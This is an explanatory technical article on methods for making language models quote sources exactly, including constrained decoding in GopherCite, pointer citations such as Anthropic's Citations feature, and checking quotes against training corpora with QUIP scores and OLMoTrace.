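Markers may also matter in the input. Jo (2026), in *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, asked a model with about one billion parameters to repeat a text and varied only the formatting. The model reproduced the text exactly in nine out of nine attempts when it was on its own line after a marker, but never when it was inside quotation marks or in a field of JSON, a common data format. Jo suggests that these formats lead the model to interpret or translate the text. The evidence is weak because it comes from one very small model, and nine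 repeats of one text are closer to one observation than to nine. A developer can easily repeat the test on the model they plan to use.

Worked examples in the prompt usually help. Without fine-tuning, Elguendouze and colleagues' models preserved between 3 and 60 per cent of the original text, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the prompt contained an example. Adding one example improved preservation in 10 of 12 comparisons. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) got decent evidence from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, with a handful of examples, but the quotes were often not verbatim, especially the longer ones.

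Asking for short quotes is sensible because one error then spoils only one quote. If errors are independent and each 50-token quote has about a 0.95 chance of being right, splitting a 500-token passage into ten such quotes means that nine or ten of them pass on average. The chance that all ten are right is still about 0.61, the same as for the unsplit passage. Jo recommends at most about 230 tokens, after a 232-token text came out intact and a repetitive one of 236 tokens did not. Very short quotes can match almost anywhere, and they are more likely to leave out a "not". One or two complete sentences is a reasonable default.

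The prompt also determines whether the model writes the claim or the quote first. Suppose the source consists of two sentences:

> The drug reduced pain in adults. The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65.

A user asks whether the drug lowers mortality in older people. In the order that Menick and colleagues chose, the model answers first and then looks for evidence. With a for the answer, e for the evidence, x for the question and c for the documents in the context, the probability of the complete response is

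P(a, e | x, c) = P(a | x, c) × P(e | a, x, c)

The first factor doesn't contain e, so the answer can't depend on the words the model quotes afterwards. If the model wrongly answers "yes", perhaps because similar drugs in its training data did lower mortality, it then has to find a quote that fits that answer. But answering first has practical advantages. A program can score the answer without the evidence, or supply a claim from elsewhere and have the model look for a supporting quote.

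If the quote comes first, the same probability splits up differently:

P(a, e | x, c) = P(e | x, c) × P(a | e, x, c)

The model now writes its answer directly after "The drug did not reduce mortality", which makes "yes" much less likely. It can also say that no passage fits before it has made any claim. But if it chooses a bad quote, such as the sentence about pain, it may answer a question about pain instead of mortality.

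Both products equal the same probability, so the order wouldn't matter for a model whose probabilities were perfectly consistent. Real models' probabilities aren't, and quoting first seems the better default for factual questions. This is based on how generation works, not on an experiment. Even a quote that comes first doesn't prove that the answer relies on it, because the model might have given the same answer without it.

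### How DeepMind trained GopherCite to quote

Menick and colleagues turned Gopher into GopherCite, a system that answers a question and supports the answer with one quote from a web page. GopherCite used an ordinary language model, although neural networks with a special copying component already existed, and had it write the claim and the quote as one string. The string contains the claim, the title of the document, and the quote, in that order. Each part has its own kind of bracket, combined with a percent sign to distinguish it from ordinary punctuation.

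The researchers had no suitable collection of answers in this format, so they used Gopher to produce its own training data. They prompted it with examples to generate tens of thousands of candidates. Prompting alone didn't keep the quotes verbatim, so they used a mask, described below, to force the quotes to match the document. For longer explanations, the model wrote only the claim, and a program picked the most similar sentences from the document as evidence.

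Paid raters then judged whether each candidate answer was plausible and supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The raters' preferences between answers had previously agreed with the researchers' at least 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers that had met both criteria. They stopped after 60 training steps to keep the model as close as possible to the original. On new questions, the fine-tuned model produced perfect verbatim quotes around 75 per cent of the time without any mask. If the quotes were 50 tokens long, that would be about one error per 170 tokens.

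A second, smaller model learned from 33,242 rated pairs of answers to predict which one raters would prefer. This reward model could rank a batch of candidate answers so that the system returned only the best, and it could supply the score for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. During reinforcement learning, a program also subtracted a penalty from the score if the quote didn't match the source, the title was wrong, or a part was missing. Such a penalty trains a model to pass a quote check on a named document, whereas some later methods reward overlap with a large corpus.

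The reward model received the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the document. It could therefore learn what makes a quote convincing, but it could not detect when the next sentence in the document retracted the quoted claim.

### Blocking tokens that do not continue the source

Even after training, about a quarter of the quotes contained an error. GopherCite prevents these errors with constrained decoding. Before picking each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one.

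The model writes the claim in its own words, so the mask must not apply there. A finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states, tracks which part of the output the model is writing. Once the model closes the claim, it has to open a title, which must match the title of a document in the context. It then has to open a quote, where the mask allows only the closing marker and tokens that continue a passage in the documents. After the closing marker, the model can write freely again.

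This example uses the source about the drug and, for simplicity, counts each word and full stop as one token. The closing marker is also available in every row after the first.

| Quote so far | Source tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Any token in the source |
| The | drug |
| The drug | reduced, did |
| The drug did | not |
| The drug did not | reduce |
| The drug did not reduce mortality in adults | over |
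| The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65. | None |

In the third row, the model might give "does" a probability of 0.50, "did" 0.36 and "reduced" 0.04, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens that the mask would remove. Without the mask, the model is most likely to choose "does", which would turn the quote into a paraphrase. With the mask, only "did" and "reduced" remain, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

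In the fourth row, the model can't skip "not", because "The drug did reduce" doesn't occur in the source. The sixth row shows why the program has to match the whole quote, not just its last few words. "In adults" occurs in both sentences, and a full stop follows it in the first. A program that looked back only two words would let the model end the sentence there and drop "over 65".

When the context contains several documents, the program should search only the one whose title the model has just written, for the same reason that a quote check starts with the named source. GopherCite largely avoided this problem by showing the model one document at a time when it generated answers.

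### GopherCite's ratings and what has changed since

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on two sets of questions. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, mostly with short factual answers, and ELI5 contains requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. The researchers filtered both sets, leaving 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5 for the main comparison, and counted an answer as good if raters found it plausible and supported.

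| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best system, choosing among 64 or 16 answers | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Best system, declining about 30% of questions | about 90% | about 80% |

GopherCite came close to the 83.5 per cent that human-written answers with human-selected evidence scored on Natural Questions. The margin of error is six or seven percentage points either way because there were so few questions. The ratings measure whether the evidence supports the answer, not whether the answer is true, and GopherCite showed no gain in truthfulness on a separate test built around common misconceptions.

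Ranking many candidate answers improved the results more than reinforcement learning did. On Natural Questions, choosing the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model raised its score by almost 30 points. In the last row of the table, the system replies "I don't know" when the reward model gives even the best candidate a low score.

When the system declines to answer some questions, it loses good answers as well as bad ones. If it answers all of 100 questions from Natural Questions, it gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it declines 30, it gives 63 good and 7 bad, so it loses 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where it loses 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones. Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a badly supported answer does.

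Guo and colleagues' tests with random strings show that models have become much better at copying since 2022, so a mask now has fewer errors to remove. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a constraint that forced models to write grammatically valid code. The constraint improved Gemma-2-2B's results by 53 per cent but Qwen-2.5-32B's only slightly. It made no difference to an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made syntax mistakes in 0.2 per cent of cases without it.

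In the same experiments, faulty constraints that blocked some valid code reduced the share of working programs by up to 97 per cent. One of the most damaging faults was a failure to allow an optional space before an equals sign. A quote mask can easily have a similar fault, because many models use one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without the space. If a quote starts in the middle of a sentence, the right first token may not occur in the tokenised source, and a mask that compares tokens will then block it. A mask that compares characters avoids this problem.

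Elguendouze and colleagues propose that a model adding tags to a text should only be able to write a tag or the next token of the source. This would leave it no copying decisions, because only one source token is ever available. Quoting is harder to constrain. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) points out that the constraint has to change as the text grows, and that quoting involves decisions about whether to copy, how far to continue and where to stop.

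Many developers can't use such a mask because it requires control over the model's token probabilities at every step, which companies that offer models over the internet often don't provide. These developers can check the quotes afterwards and ask the model again when one doesn't match, or have the model name a passage and let software copy it.

### A real quote can still be irrelevant

Constrained decoding guarantees that the quoted words exist in the stored text, but the model still chooses which words to quote. In the example about the drug, the model can't delete "not" from the middle of a quote, but it can start the quote after "not". The quote "reduce mortality in adults over 65" is a continuous stretch of the source, so every token passes the mask, but it suggests the opposite of the finding.

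The mask also checks only the next token. In the third row of the walkthrough, the model has a 10 per cent chance of picking "reduced". If it does, it can't go back. It can only continue with the sentence about pain or close the quote, and either way the quote matches the source but doesn't answer the question.

Menick and colleagues' tests show that the guarantee achieves little by itself. When they prompted Gopher, without fine-tuning, to answer ELI5 questions and write its own quotes under the mask, raters found 20.7 per cent of the answers good. The figure was 42.1 per cent when Gopher wrote only the answer and a simple program picked the sentences from the document that shared the most wording with the answer. Both versions quoted only real text, so invented quotes can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from the answers themselves, because the second version also chose among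 eight candidates by how well they matched the documents.

GopherCite's finite-state machine can make the model quote irrelevant text, because after finishing a claim the model has to name a document and quote from it, whether or not the document contains anything useful. When asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines about closed shops, silent streets and the pubs running dry, none of which included a date. The raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported.

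Without the mask, a model that has no evidence for a date may invent a line containing one, which a quote check would catch. The mask forces the model to quote a real line instead, so the quote passes even if it doesn't support the date. Because a failed quote check is sometimes the only sign that the model had nothing to support its claim, developers who use constrained decoding need another way to notice missing evidence, such as GopherCite's reward model or a rule that lets the model leave the quote out.

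## Pointing to a passage instead of copying it

In a pointer citation, the model names a passage in the source, and ordinary software copies the stored text into the answer, so the model can't miscopy it. Unlike constrained decoding, this also works with models that developers can only reach over the internet.

### From numbered sentences to a displayed quote

Before the model sees the source, a program cuts it into passages, numbers them, and records where each one starts and ends. Suppose the source is the short report about the drug, with a third sentence added. Character positions start at 0, and each passage's end is the position just after its last character.

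| Number | Start | End | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 | The drug reduced pain in adults. |
| 2 | 33 | 85 | The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65. |
| 3 | 86 | 128 | It shortened hospital stays in this group. |

The program gives the model the numbered sentences and the question "Does the drug help people over 65 live longer?", and tells it to end each claim with the number of a supporting sentence. The model writes:

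> No, it did not lower their death rate. #2

The program finds the marker, copies characters 33 to 85 from the stored report, and shows the user:

> No, it did not lower their death rate.
>
> "The drug did not reduce mortality in adults over 65." (Trial report, sentence 2)

A marker such as #2-3 can point to several consecutive sentences. The whole check is then very short:

```
N = number of passages in the source
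for each marker #a-b in the answer:      # "#2" means "#2-2"
    if 1 <= a <= b <= N:  show the source from the start of a to the end of b
    else:                 report INVALID_POINTER
```

The displayed quote is a slice of the stored text, so it is always an exact match, however long the passage is. The program needs no normalisation or similarity threshold. It only has to check that the number is valid.

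This guarantee covers only the text that the software inserts. The model can still put invented words between quotation marks in its own prose, so a developer should run an ordinary quote check on that part of the answer. Any scanning errors in the stored text will also appear in the displayed quote.

### A valid number can point to the wrong sentence

If the model writes #7, the program rejects the pointer because the report has only three sentences. If it writes #1, the program accepts the pointer and displays a genuine but irrelevant quote, "The drug reduced pain in adults", under a claim about death rates.

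The model can also choose the right sentence and misstate it. If it writes "Yes, it lowered their death rate. #2", the software displays the correct quote directly below a claim that contradicts it. A user who reads both will notice, but one who only sees that the claim has a quote may trust it more than they would without the quote.

A mistake in a passage number is also harder to detect than a mistake in a copied sentence. In a document of 300 numbered sentences, changing the last digit of 142 always gives another valid number. A developer could instead label the passages with random codes such as "k7f2", so that most mistakes would produce a code that isn't in use.

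Editing the source causes a similar problem. If someone adds a sentence near the top, an old pointer to sentence 142 will bring up the sentence that used to be number 141. The software has to keep the version that the model read.

### Deterministic Quoting

Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a version of this method in April 2024 and called it Deterministic Quoting. He argued that any text a language model reproduces may differ from the source, and that healthcare can't rely on users to check it. His software therefore shows quotes in blue boxes and the model's own prose on a white background. The model has read the quoted passages, but the software copies them into the boxes directly from a database.

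The basic version modifies an ordinary retrieval system. A program cuts the documents into passages of about a paragraph, preferably at natural boundaries, because the software can only display whole passages. Each passage gets a unique reference string, such as the title and section number of a medical classification. To quote a passage, the model writes its string, and the software looks up the string and inserts the stored text. If the string isn't in the index, the quote is invalid. Making the strings unique takes some care, because several documents may have a "Section 1: Introduction" and a collection may hold several revisions of the same document.

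Yeung's example prompt also tells the model to write out the whole passage, which the software then discards. This wastes tokens, but the software could instead compare that text with the stored passage. If the two differ greatly, the model probably pointed to the wrong passage.

Yeung compared the method with a standard retrieval system using ChatGPT 4 on 60 cases from a private dataset. Hallucinations in the prose fell from 12 to 2 per cent of cases, or from about seven cases to one. The share with relevant quotes or data rose from 90 to 92 per cent, or by one case. He calls these results preliminary, and there are too few cases to show that pointers improve the prose. Irrelevant passages remain a problem, since about five of the 60 cases still had one. The blue boxes contained no invented text because the design prevents it.

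### Anthropic's Citations feature

Willison (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that Yeung's method takes careful prompting and complicated code, and that a feature Anthropic had just launched does the difficult parts. The feature is available through Anthropic's API, the interface other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude.

According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, a developer sends one or more documents and turns on citations. Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes its pointers in an internal format, which the software converts into quoted text and a location, whose form depends on the document type.

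| Document type | Smallest passage Claude can cite | Location in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | A sentence | Start and end characters, counted from 0 |
| PDF | A sentence | Start and end pages, counted from 1 |
| Custom content | A block chosen by the developer | Start and end blocks, counted from 0 |

In each case the passage stops just before the end number, as in the table of sentences about the drug. Anthropic's example document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When a user asks about both colours, the response cites characters 0 to 20 for the grass, including the space after the full stop, and characters 20 to 36 for the sky.

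For a PDF, the response gives the quoted sentence and its page number, but not its position on the page. An application that highlights the sentence therefore has to search the page for it, and may run into the usual matching problems with hyphens and ligatures. Claude can't cite images or scans that contain no extractable text. It can read a document's title and the notes a developer supplies as context, but can't cite them. If a report's date appears only in those notes, Claude may state the date but can't support it with a citation.

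In May 2026, Anthropic promised in its documentation that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current page omits this sentence but describes the same mechanism. Neither version guarantees a citation for every statement. Anthropic also warns that when developers ask Claude to fill in a list of fields, the API doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for each one. A prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few citations or none. The developer's program therefore has to check for missing citations as well as invalid ones.

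In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) claimed that the feature beat most custom-built alternatives in internal tests and raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15 per cent, which is the best case rather than the average. The announcement also quotes the head of Endex, a customer that builds software for financial firms, who says that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10 per cent to zero. That is plausible because valid pointers prevent both kinds of error, but the figure doesn't measure how often Claude cited the right passage.

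### Similar features from Google and Amazon

Google's File Search tool for Gemini models cuts uploaded files into passages and retrieves those that seem relevant to the question. Developers can set the maximum length and overlap of the passages. The answer includes citations with a file name and a source. TechWyse's *Google Expands Gemini API File Search With Multimodal Retrieval* reports that Google added page-level citations in May 2026. For a long PDF, a page number is much more useful than a file name, but the reader still has to find the relevant sentence on the page.

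Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has a format for citing search results, but AWS's *SearchResultBlock* documentation lists only Claude models as supporting it. The format is another way to use Anthropic's feature rather than an independent alternative.

### Training a model to cite sentence numbers

Some models are bad at choosing sentence numbers unless they have trained on the task. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave models long documents with numbered sentences and asked them to cite single sentences or ranges. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement (recall) and whether each citation was relevant (precision). Citation F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

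| Model | Citation F1 | Average length of a cited passage |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 tokens |
| LongCite-9B | 69.2 | 91 tokens |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 tokens |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 100 tokens |

The commercial models in this table are now old, so the ranking matters less than the effect of training. LongCite-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from the same base model, but LongCite-8B was fine-tuned on 44,600 machine-generated examples of answers with citations, along with general instruction data. Without such training, the smaller models often wrote citations in the wrong format or found no evidence.

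A longer passage is more likely to contain the evidence. GPT-4o's citations averaged about six sentences, which helps its score but gives the user more to read.

Asking a model to cite while it answers can also make the answers worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to add citations. Training a model to cite removed this problem. LongCite-8B scored 71.7, compared with 67.6 for a version trained on the same answers without citations. A model can also answer first and add the citations in a second step. GLM-4, which generated the training examples, did this without changing its answers, so they were no less correct, but the user has to wait longer.

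*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) introduces ArchEHR-QA, a set of 134 patients' questions about their hospital records. Answering first also worked best on this dataset, which is some evidence against making a model choose its evidence before it answers. The best model still scored only 51.8 per cent on citing the right sentences.

### Extracting the answer from the source

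Verbatim RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), an open-source system from the company KR Labs, uses pointers for nearly the whole answer. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes how it works. One model selects the relevant sentences from a patient's notes, a language model drafts a template with a short introduction, and software inserts the selected sentences word for word.

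Verbatim RAG could copy sentences perfectly, but on the ArchEHR-QA test only 48.1 per cent of the sentences it cited were ones that annotators had marked as essential to the answer. It found 56.8 per cent of the essential sentences. Of the sentences that the organisers' baseline cited, 71.6 per cent were essential, but it found only 21.9 per cent of the essential sentences.

In one of the published examples, genuine sentences form a misleading answer. The template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and introduces three sentences from the notes. The first mentions a ruptured aortic aneurysm, which is the reason for the operation. The second describes the operation itself, and the third reports that the wound is healing well. The model's introduction wrongly presents these last two as reasons for the repair.

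The contest also limited answers to 75 words, so a language model had to shorten many of them after the software inserted the sentences. In the same example, the shortened answer rewords the second sentence but keeps its number, so a valid pointer now appears beside text that is no longer a quote. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A developer who needs shorter answers could drop whole sentences instead of rewriting them.

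In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the system to more than 100,000 research papers on language processing. They trained a small model, with 150 million parameters, to label each token in a passage as evidence or not. This model can't write text, so it can't invent a quote. The larger language models they compared it with had to reproduce the relevant text, so they could make copying errors.

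The test compared the words each model selected with those human annotators had selected for 100 pairs of a search query and a passage. The small model had a word-level F1 of 53.6, against 48.7 for GLM-5, the best of the large models. About 65 per cent of the words the small model selected were correct, but it found only 45 per cent of the relevant words.

The small model's main strength was selecting nothing from irrelevant passages. Annotators found nothing relevant in 53 of the passages, and the small model selected nothing in 60. One version of the Mistral model selected nothing in only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant passages. The five-point lead over GLM-5 is less certain, because the test contained only 20 different queries. The researchers also did the annotation themselves and could not properly measure how well they agreed.

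Because the model selects individual tokens, it can also start a span just after "not", as a model can under constrained decoding. The software joins spans no more than 20 characters apart, so it would restore a "not" that the model skipped in the middle of a sentence, but it can't restore one before the first selected word.

A purely extractive system also works poorly for questions that no passage answers directly. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025), a post introducing the software, recommends ordinary generation for questions such as "What are the main themes?"

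### Choosing between pointers and written quotes

A model can write out a quote of just a few words, but a pointer brings up the whole passage. In one of Anthropic's examples, a claim about API keys comes with a block of text that also covers rate limits. Anthropic's *Search results* advises developers to break long content into smaller blocks so that Claude can cite it more precisely.

Whole sentences are usually the best unit here too, since fixed-length passages can begin or end mid-sentence. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues had GLM-4 cite numbered sentences instead of 128-token passages, its citation F1 rose from 51.6 to 65.4.

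But a sentence often depends on the ones around it. Sentence 3 of the drug report, "It shortened hospital stays in this group", makes little sense without sentence 2. The same problem appeared in Willison's test, when he asked Claude about the trends in one of his articles. One quote began "this has changed completely in the past twelve months", without the earlier text that explains what "this" was.

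Such gaps can also affect measurements. Human raters gave LongCite-8B a citation F1 of 82.6 on one part of the benchmark, while GPT-4o gave it 67.4. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower scores to unclear references in the cited sentences, such as "he" or "our method". A model can avoid this by citing a range of sentences, and software can show the sentences before and after the quote in a lighter colour. Written quotes have the same weakness, but the software has to find the quote in the source before it can show the surrounding sentences.

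Pointers save output tokens but add input tokens. Ten quotes of 50 tokens each take 500 output tokens, while ten pointers might take 50. Numbering a document of 1,000 sentences could add 4,000 input tokens, at four tokens per number. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the pointers save the equivalent of only 2,250 input tokens, so written quotes are cheaper for a single answer. Pointers become cheaper when a system answers many questions about the same document and can reuse the processed input at a discount. They also take less time to generate. With Anthropic's feature, customers don't pay output prices for the quoted text, and the company says input tokens increase slightly.

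Pointers work only if the software has the text. A model may have memorized a line from a novel that isn't in the document collection, but that line has no passage number. The model can still write the line out, and someone with a copy of the book can check it later. A system that allows only pointers has to leave the quote out, which is safer when nobody will check it.

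## Checking quotes against a training corpus

People often ask a chatbot a question without giving it any documents, so the model answers from what it retained in training. If it reproduces a sentence from Wikipedia, a checker has no supplied text to compare it with and has to search everything the sentence might have come from, which can mean hundreds of gigabytes or more. Reading all of that text for every quote would be far too slow, so researchers prepare the corpus in advance.

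### The QUIP score

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced the QUIP score (short for Quoted Information Precision), which measures how much of a text also occurs in a chosen corpus. It counts character 25-grams, which are stretches of 25 consecutive characters, or about five words. For a text Y and a corpus C:

QUIP(Y; C) = (number of 25-grams in Y that occur in C) / (number of 25-grams in Y)

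The stretches overlap, because one starts at every character that has at least 24 more after it. A 100-character string therefore contains 76 stretches, and it scores 100 per cent if the corpus contains an exact copy of it. Changing its 50th character stops the 25 stretches that start at characters 26 to 50 from matching, so the score falls to 51/76, or 67 per cent. Changing only the first character affects one stretch, so the score falls to 99 per cent.

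A small change in a short quote lowers the QUIP score sharply. The sentence about the committee and the drug, without its "not", had an edit-distance similarity of 94.8 per cent to the original. Its QUIP score is only 65 per cent, because 17 of its 49 stretches span the point where the word was removed. As with edit distance, though, one error counts for less in a longer text, and a 1,000-character answer with one wrong character scores at least 97 per cent. QUIP is therefore better for measuring how much of an answer is copied than for testing whether a particular quote is exact.

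It also ignores quotation marks. In this line of research, "quoting" means any overlap with the corpus, whether or not the answer presents the words as a quote.

Even unrelated text scores above zero. Weller and colleagues scored 1,000 Wikipedia pages against Wikipedia and got an average of 99.9 per cent, while 1,000 random documents from the Pile, a large public training corpus, averaged 17 per cent. They also read 200 model answers, 50 from each quarter of the scale, and found that answers that copied more from Wikipedia contained hallucinations less often. The rate was between 20 and 22 per cent in the lower two quarters, 12 per cent in the third and 6 per cent in the top one.

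### How a Bloom filter finds a string

Weller and colleagues estimate that an ordinary n-gram counter would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory for Wikipedia alone. They used a Bloom filter instead, following *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023).

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all set to 0 at first, with k hash functions. Each hash function turns a string into a position in the row, and always gives the same position for the same string. To store a string, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a string, it computes the positions again. If any of the bits is 0, the string is definitely not in the set. If they are all 1, the string is probably there, but other strings may have set the same bits between them. After n strings, the probability of such a false positive is approximately

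p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 14 bits per string (m/n = 14) and ten hash functions, about 51 per cent of the bits are 1. A string that isn't in the set passes only if all ten of its positions hold a 1, which happens about 0.12 per cent of the time.

Marone and Van Durme's filter for the Pile also uses about 14 bits per string. It takes up 27 GB, about 3 per cent of the text's size, and answers most queries within milliseconds. When they tested it on New York Times articles published after the Pile was complete, it wrongly accepted 0.07 per cent of the strings that weren't in the corpus.

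That filter saves space by storing only non-overlapping strings of 50 characters. QUIP needs every overlapping 25-gram to be stored, because with only non-overlapping ones, even a perfect copy would match at just one position in 25 and score about 4 per cent.

### "According to" prompting

Weller and colleagues used the QUIP score to test whether a model copies more from a source when the prompt asks it to use that source. They called this "according to" prompting, after the phrase journalists use. The most effective wording was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". On Natural Questions, the set of Google queries DeepMind used to test GopherCite, this prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8 to 37.0 per cent. Asking for information from Reddit lowered it to 26.5 per cent.

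Asking for a direct quote worked less well. One such prompt raised the score only to 33.8 per cent and lowered the share of correct answers from 32.9 to 27.6 per cent. The best prompt raised the share of correct answers slightly, from 32.9 to 33.9 per cent.

The researchers also tried the best prompt on other models, including GPT-4, Koala 7B and FLAN-T5 XXL. Scores rose by 5 to 105 per cent compared with asking the plain question, and FLAN-T5 XXL gained the most. Smaller versions of the same model families did not improve or got worse.

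More copying didn't always mean a better answer. One question asked for the missing words in the slogan of Smokey Bear, the mascot of a US campaign against forest fires. With the Wikipedia prompt, GPT-J Instruct answered "Only you can remember" and added an explanation. This explanation shared more wording with Wikipedia than the model's previous attempt, which was equally wrong.

### Quote-Tuning

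In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to copy more, using a method they call Quote-Tuning. The method needs no human ratings because it uses the QUIP score to pick the better of two answers.

For each question, the model writes 32 answers, and a program scores them against Wikipedia. The program looks for two answers whose scores differ by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differ by less than 10 per cent. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. Suppose four of the answers are:

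| Answer | QUIP score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 120 tokens |
| B | 55% | 118 tokens |
| C | 49% | 115 tokens |
| D | 30% | 121 tokens |

A and B are too close in score. A and C qualify, as does every pair that includes D, but A and C have the highest average, so A becomes the preferred answer and C the rejected one. The length rule keeps the model from learning to write longer or shorter answers instead of copying more.

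The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(A) / P₀(A)) − log(P(C) / P₀(C))])

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, P₀ is the original model's probability, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes A more likely relative to C than it was under the original model.

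| Model | Task | QUIP before | QUIP after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Continuing Wikipedia passages | 25.7% | 59.2% | 130% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Natural Questions | 34.9% | 54.5% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ELI5, after training on Natural Questions | 26.8% | 41.4% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 30.0% | 44.9% | 50% |
| Starling 7B | Natural Questions | 33.8% | 44.4% | 31% |
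| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 33.0% | 43.0% | 30% |

The widely quoted gain of "up to 130 per cent" comes from the first row, where a model without chat training had to continue a Wikipedia passage from its first 32 tokens. Even there, the output's similarity to the real passage, measured by shared wording (ROUGE-L), rose only from 21.8 to 23.1 per cent. The model seems to have learned to use more of Wikipedia's phrases without recalling much more of the particular article.

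Much of the gain is also available without training. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest QUIP score brought Llama 2 7B Chat to 50.4 per cent on Natural Questions. However, this method requires 32 answers for every question, whereas Quote-Tuning trains the model only once.

The extra copying did little harm to the answers. On Natural Questions, every model's answers became slightly more similar to the reference answers, as scored automatically rather than by people. Llama 2 7B Chat lost less than two percentage points on each of four tests of general ability. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of its answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 per cent.

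Some of the improvement in truthfulness came from caution. When asked who first described insanity as doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results, the original model answered that people often attribute the line to Albert Einstein. The tuned model added that it is unclear whether he said it, which is a better answer. But when asked whether rats can cook, the tuned model replied "I have no information about the cooking abilities of rats", which counts as truthful but not informative.

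These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Copying from training data can be undesirable, for example when the text is private or under copyright, and *ParaPO* (2025) trains models to copy less.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A Bloom filter can indicate that a string is in the corpus, but not where. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that also finds the documents containing the string. The tool works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For the largest model it supported at launch, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

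OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, much like a dictionary. Suppose the corpus contains "the drug did not reduce mortality" and "the drug reduced pain", and the answer contains "the drug did not cure anyone". In the sorted list, the answer's phrase would come just before "the drug did not reduce mortality". The longest match is always with one of the two neighbouring entries, so the program compares the phrase only with those and finds the match "the drug did not". Finding the phrase's place in the list takes about 40 steps even in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

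The program repeats this from every token in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the matches with the most unusual wording, about 23 for an answer of typical length, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the question and the answer. GPT-4o rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents as relevant; the rest shared some wording with the answer but didn't fit its subject well. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

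Most matches seem to be short phrases rather than whole passages. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built an open-source version called SimpleTrace and used it on three models, including OLMo 3 32B. The longest stretch an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, and 25 to 32 tokens when it was the opening of a training document. The ordinary prompts didn't ask for quotes, so their results don't measure how well the models can quote on request.

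A small change can also hide the origin of a longer passage. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke the matches into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a book passage that a model had an estimated zero probability of reproducing exactly, but an 86 per cent probability of reproducing with at most five edits. An exact search would miss those near-copies, which is appropriate when checking a quote but would understate how much a model has memorised.

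### A false sentence with a perfect score

Overlap with a corpus can come from several documents at once. Suppose the corpus contains these two true sentences:

Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, and Linus Pauling received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954.

A model writes "Marie Curie was awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954." This is false, since Curie died in 1934, but its QUIP score is 100 per cent. The sentence joins parts of two source sentences that share 32 characters in the middle, counting the spaces at both ends. A 25-character window is too short to extend past both ends of the shared text, so every window fits inside one source sentence or the other.

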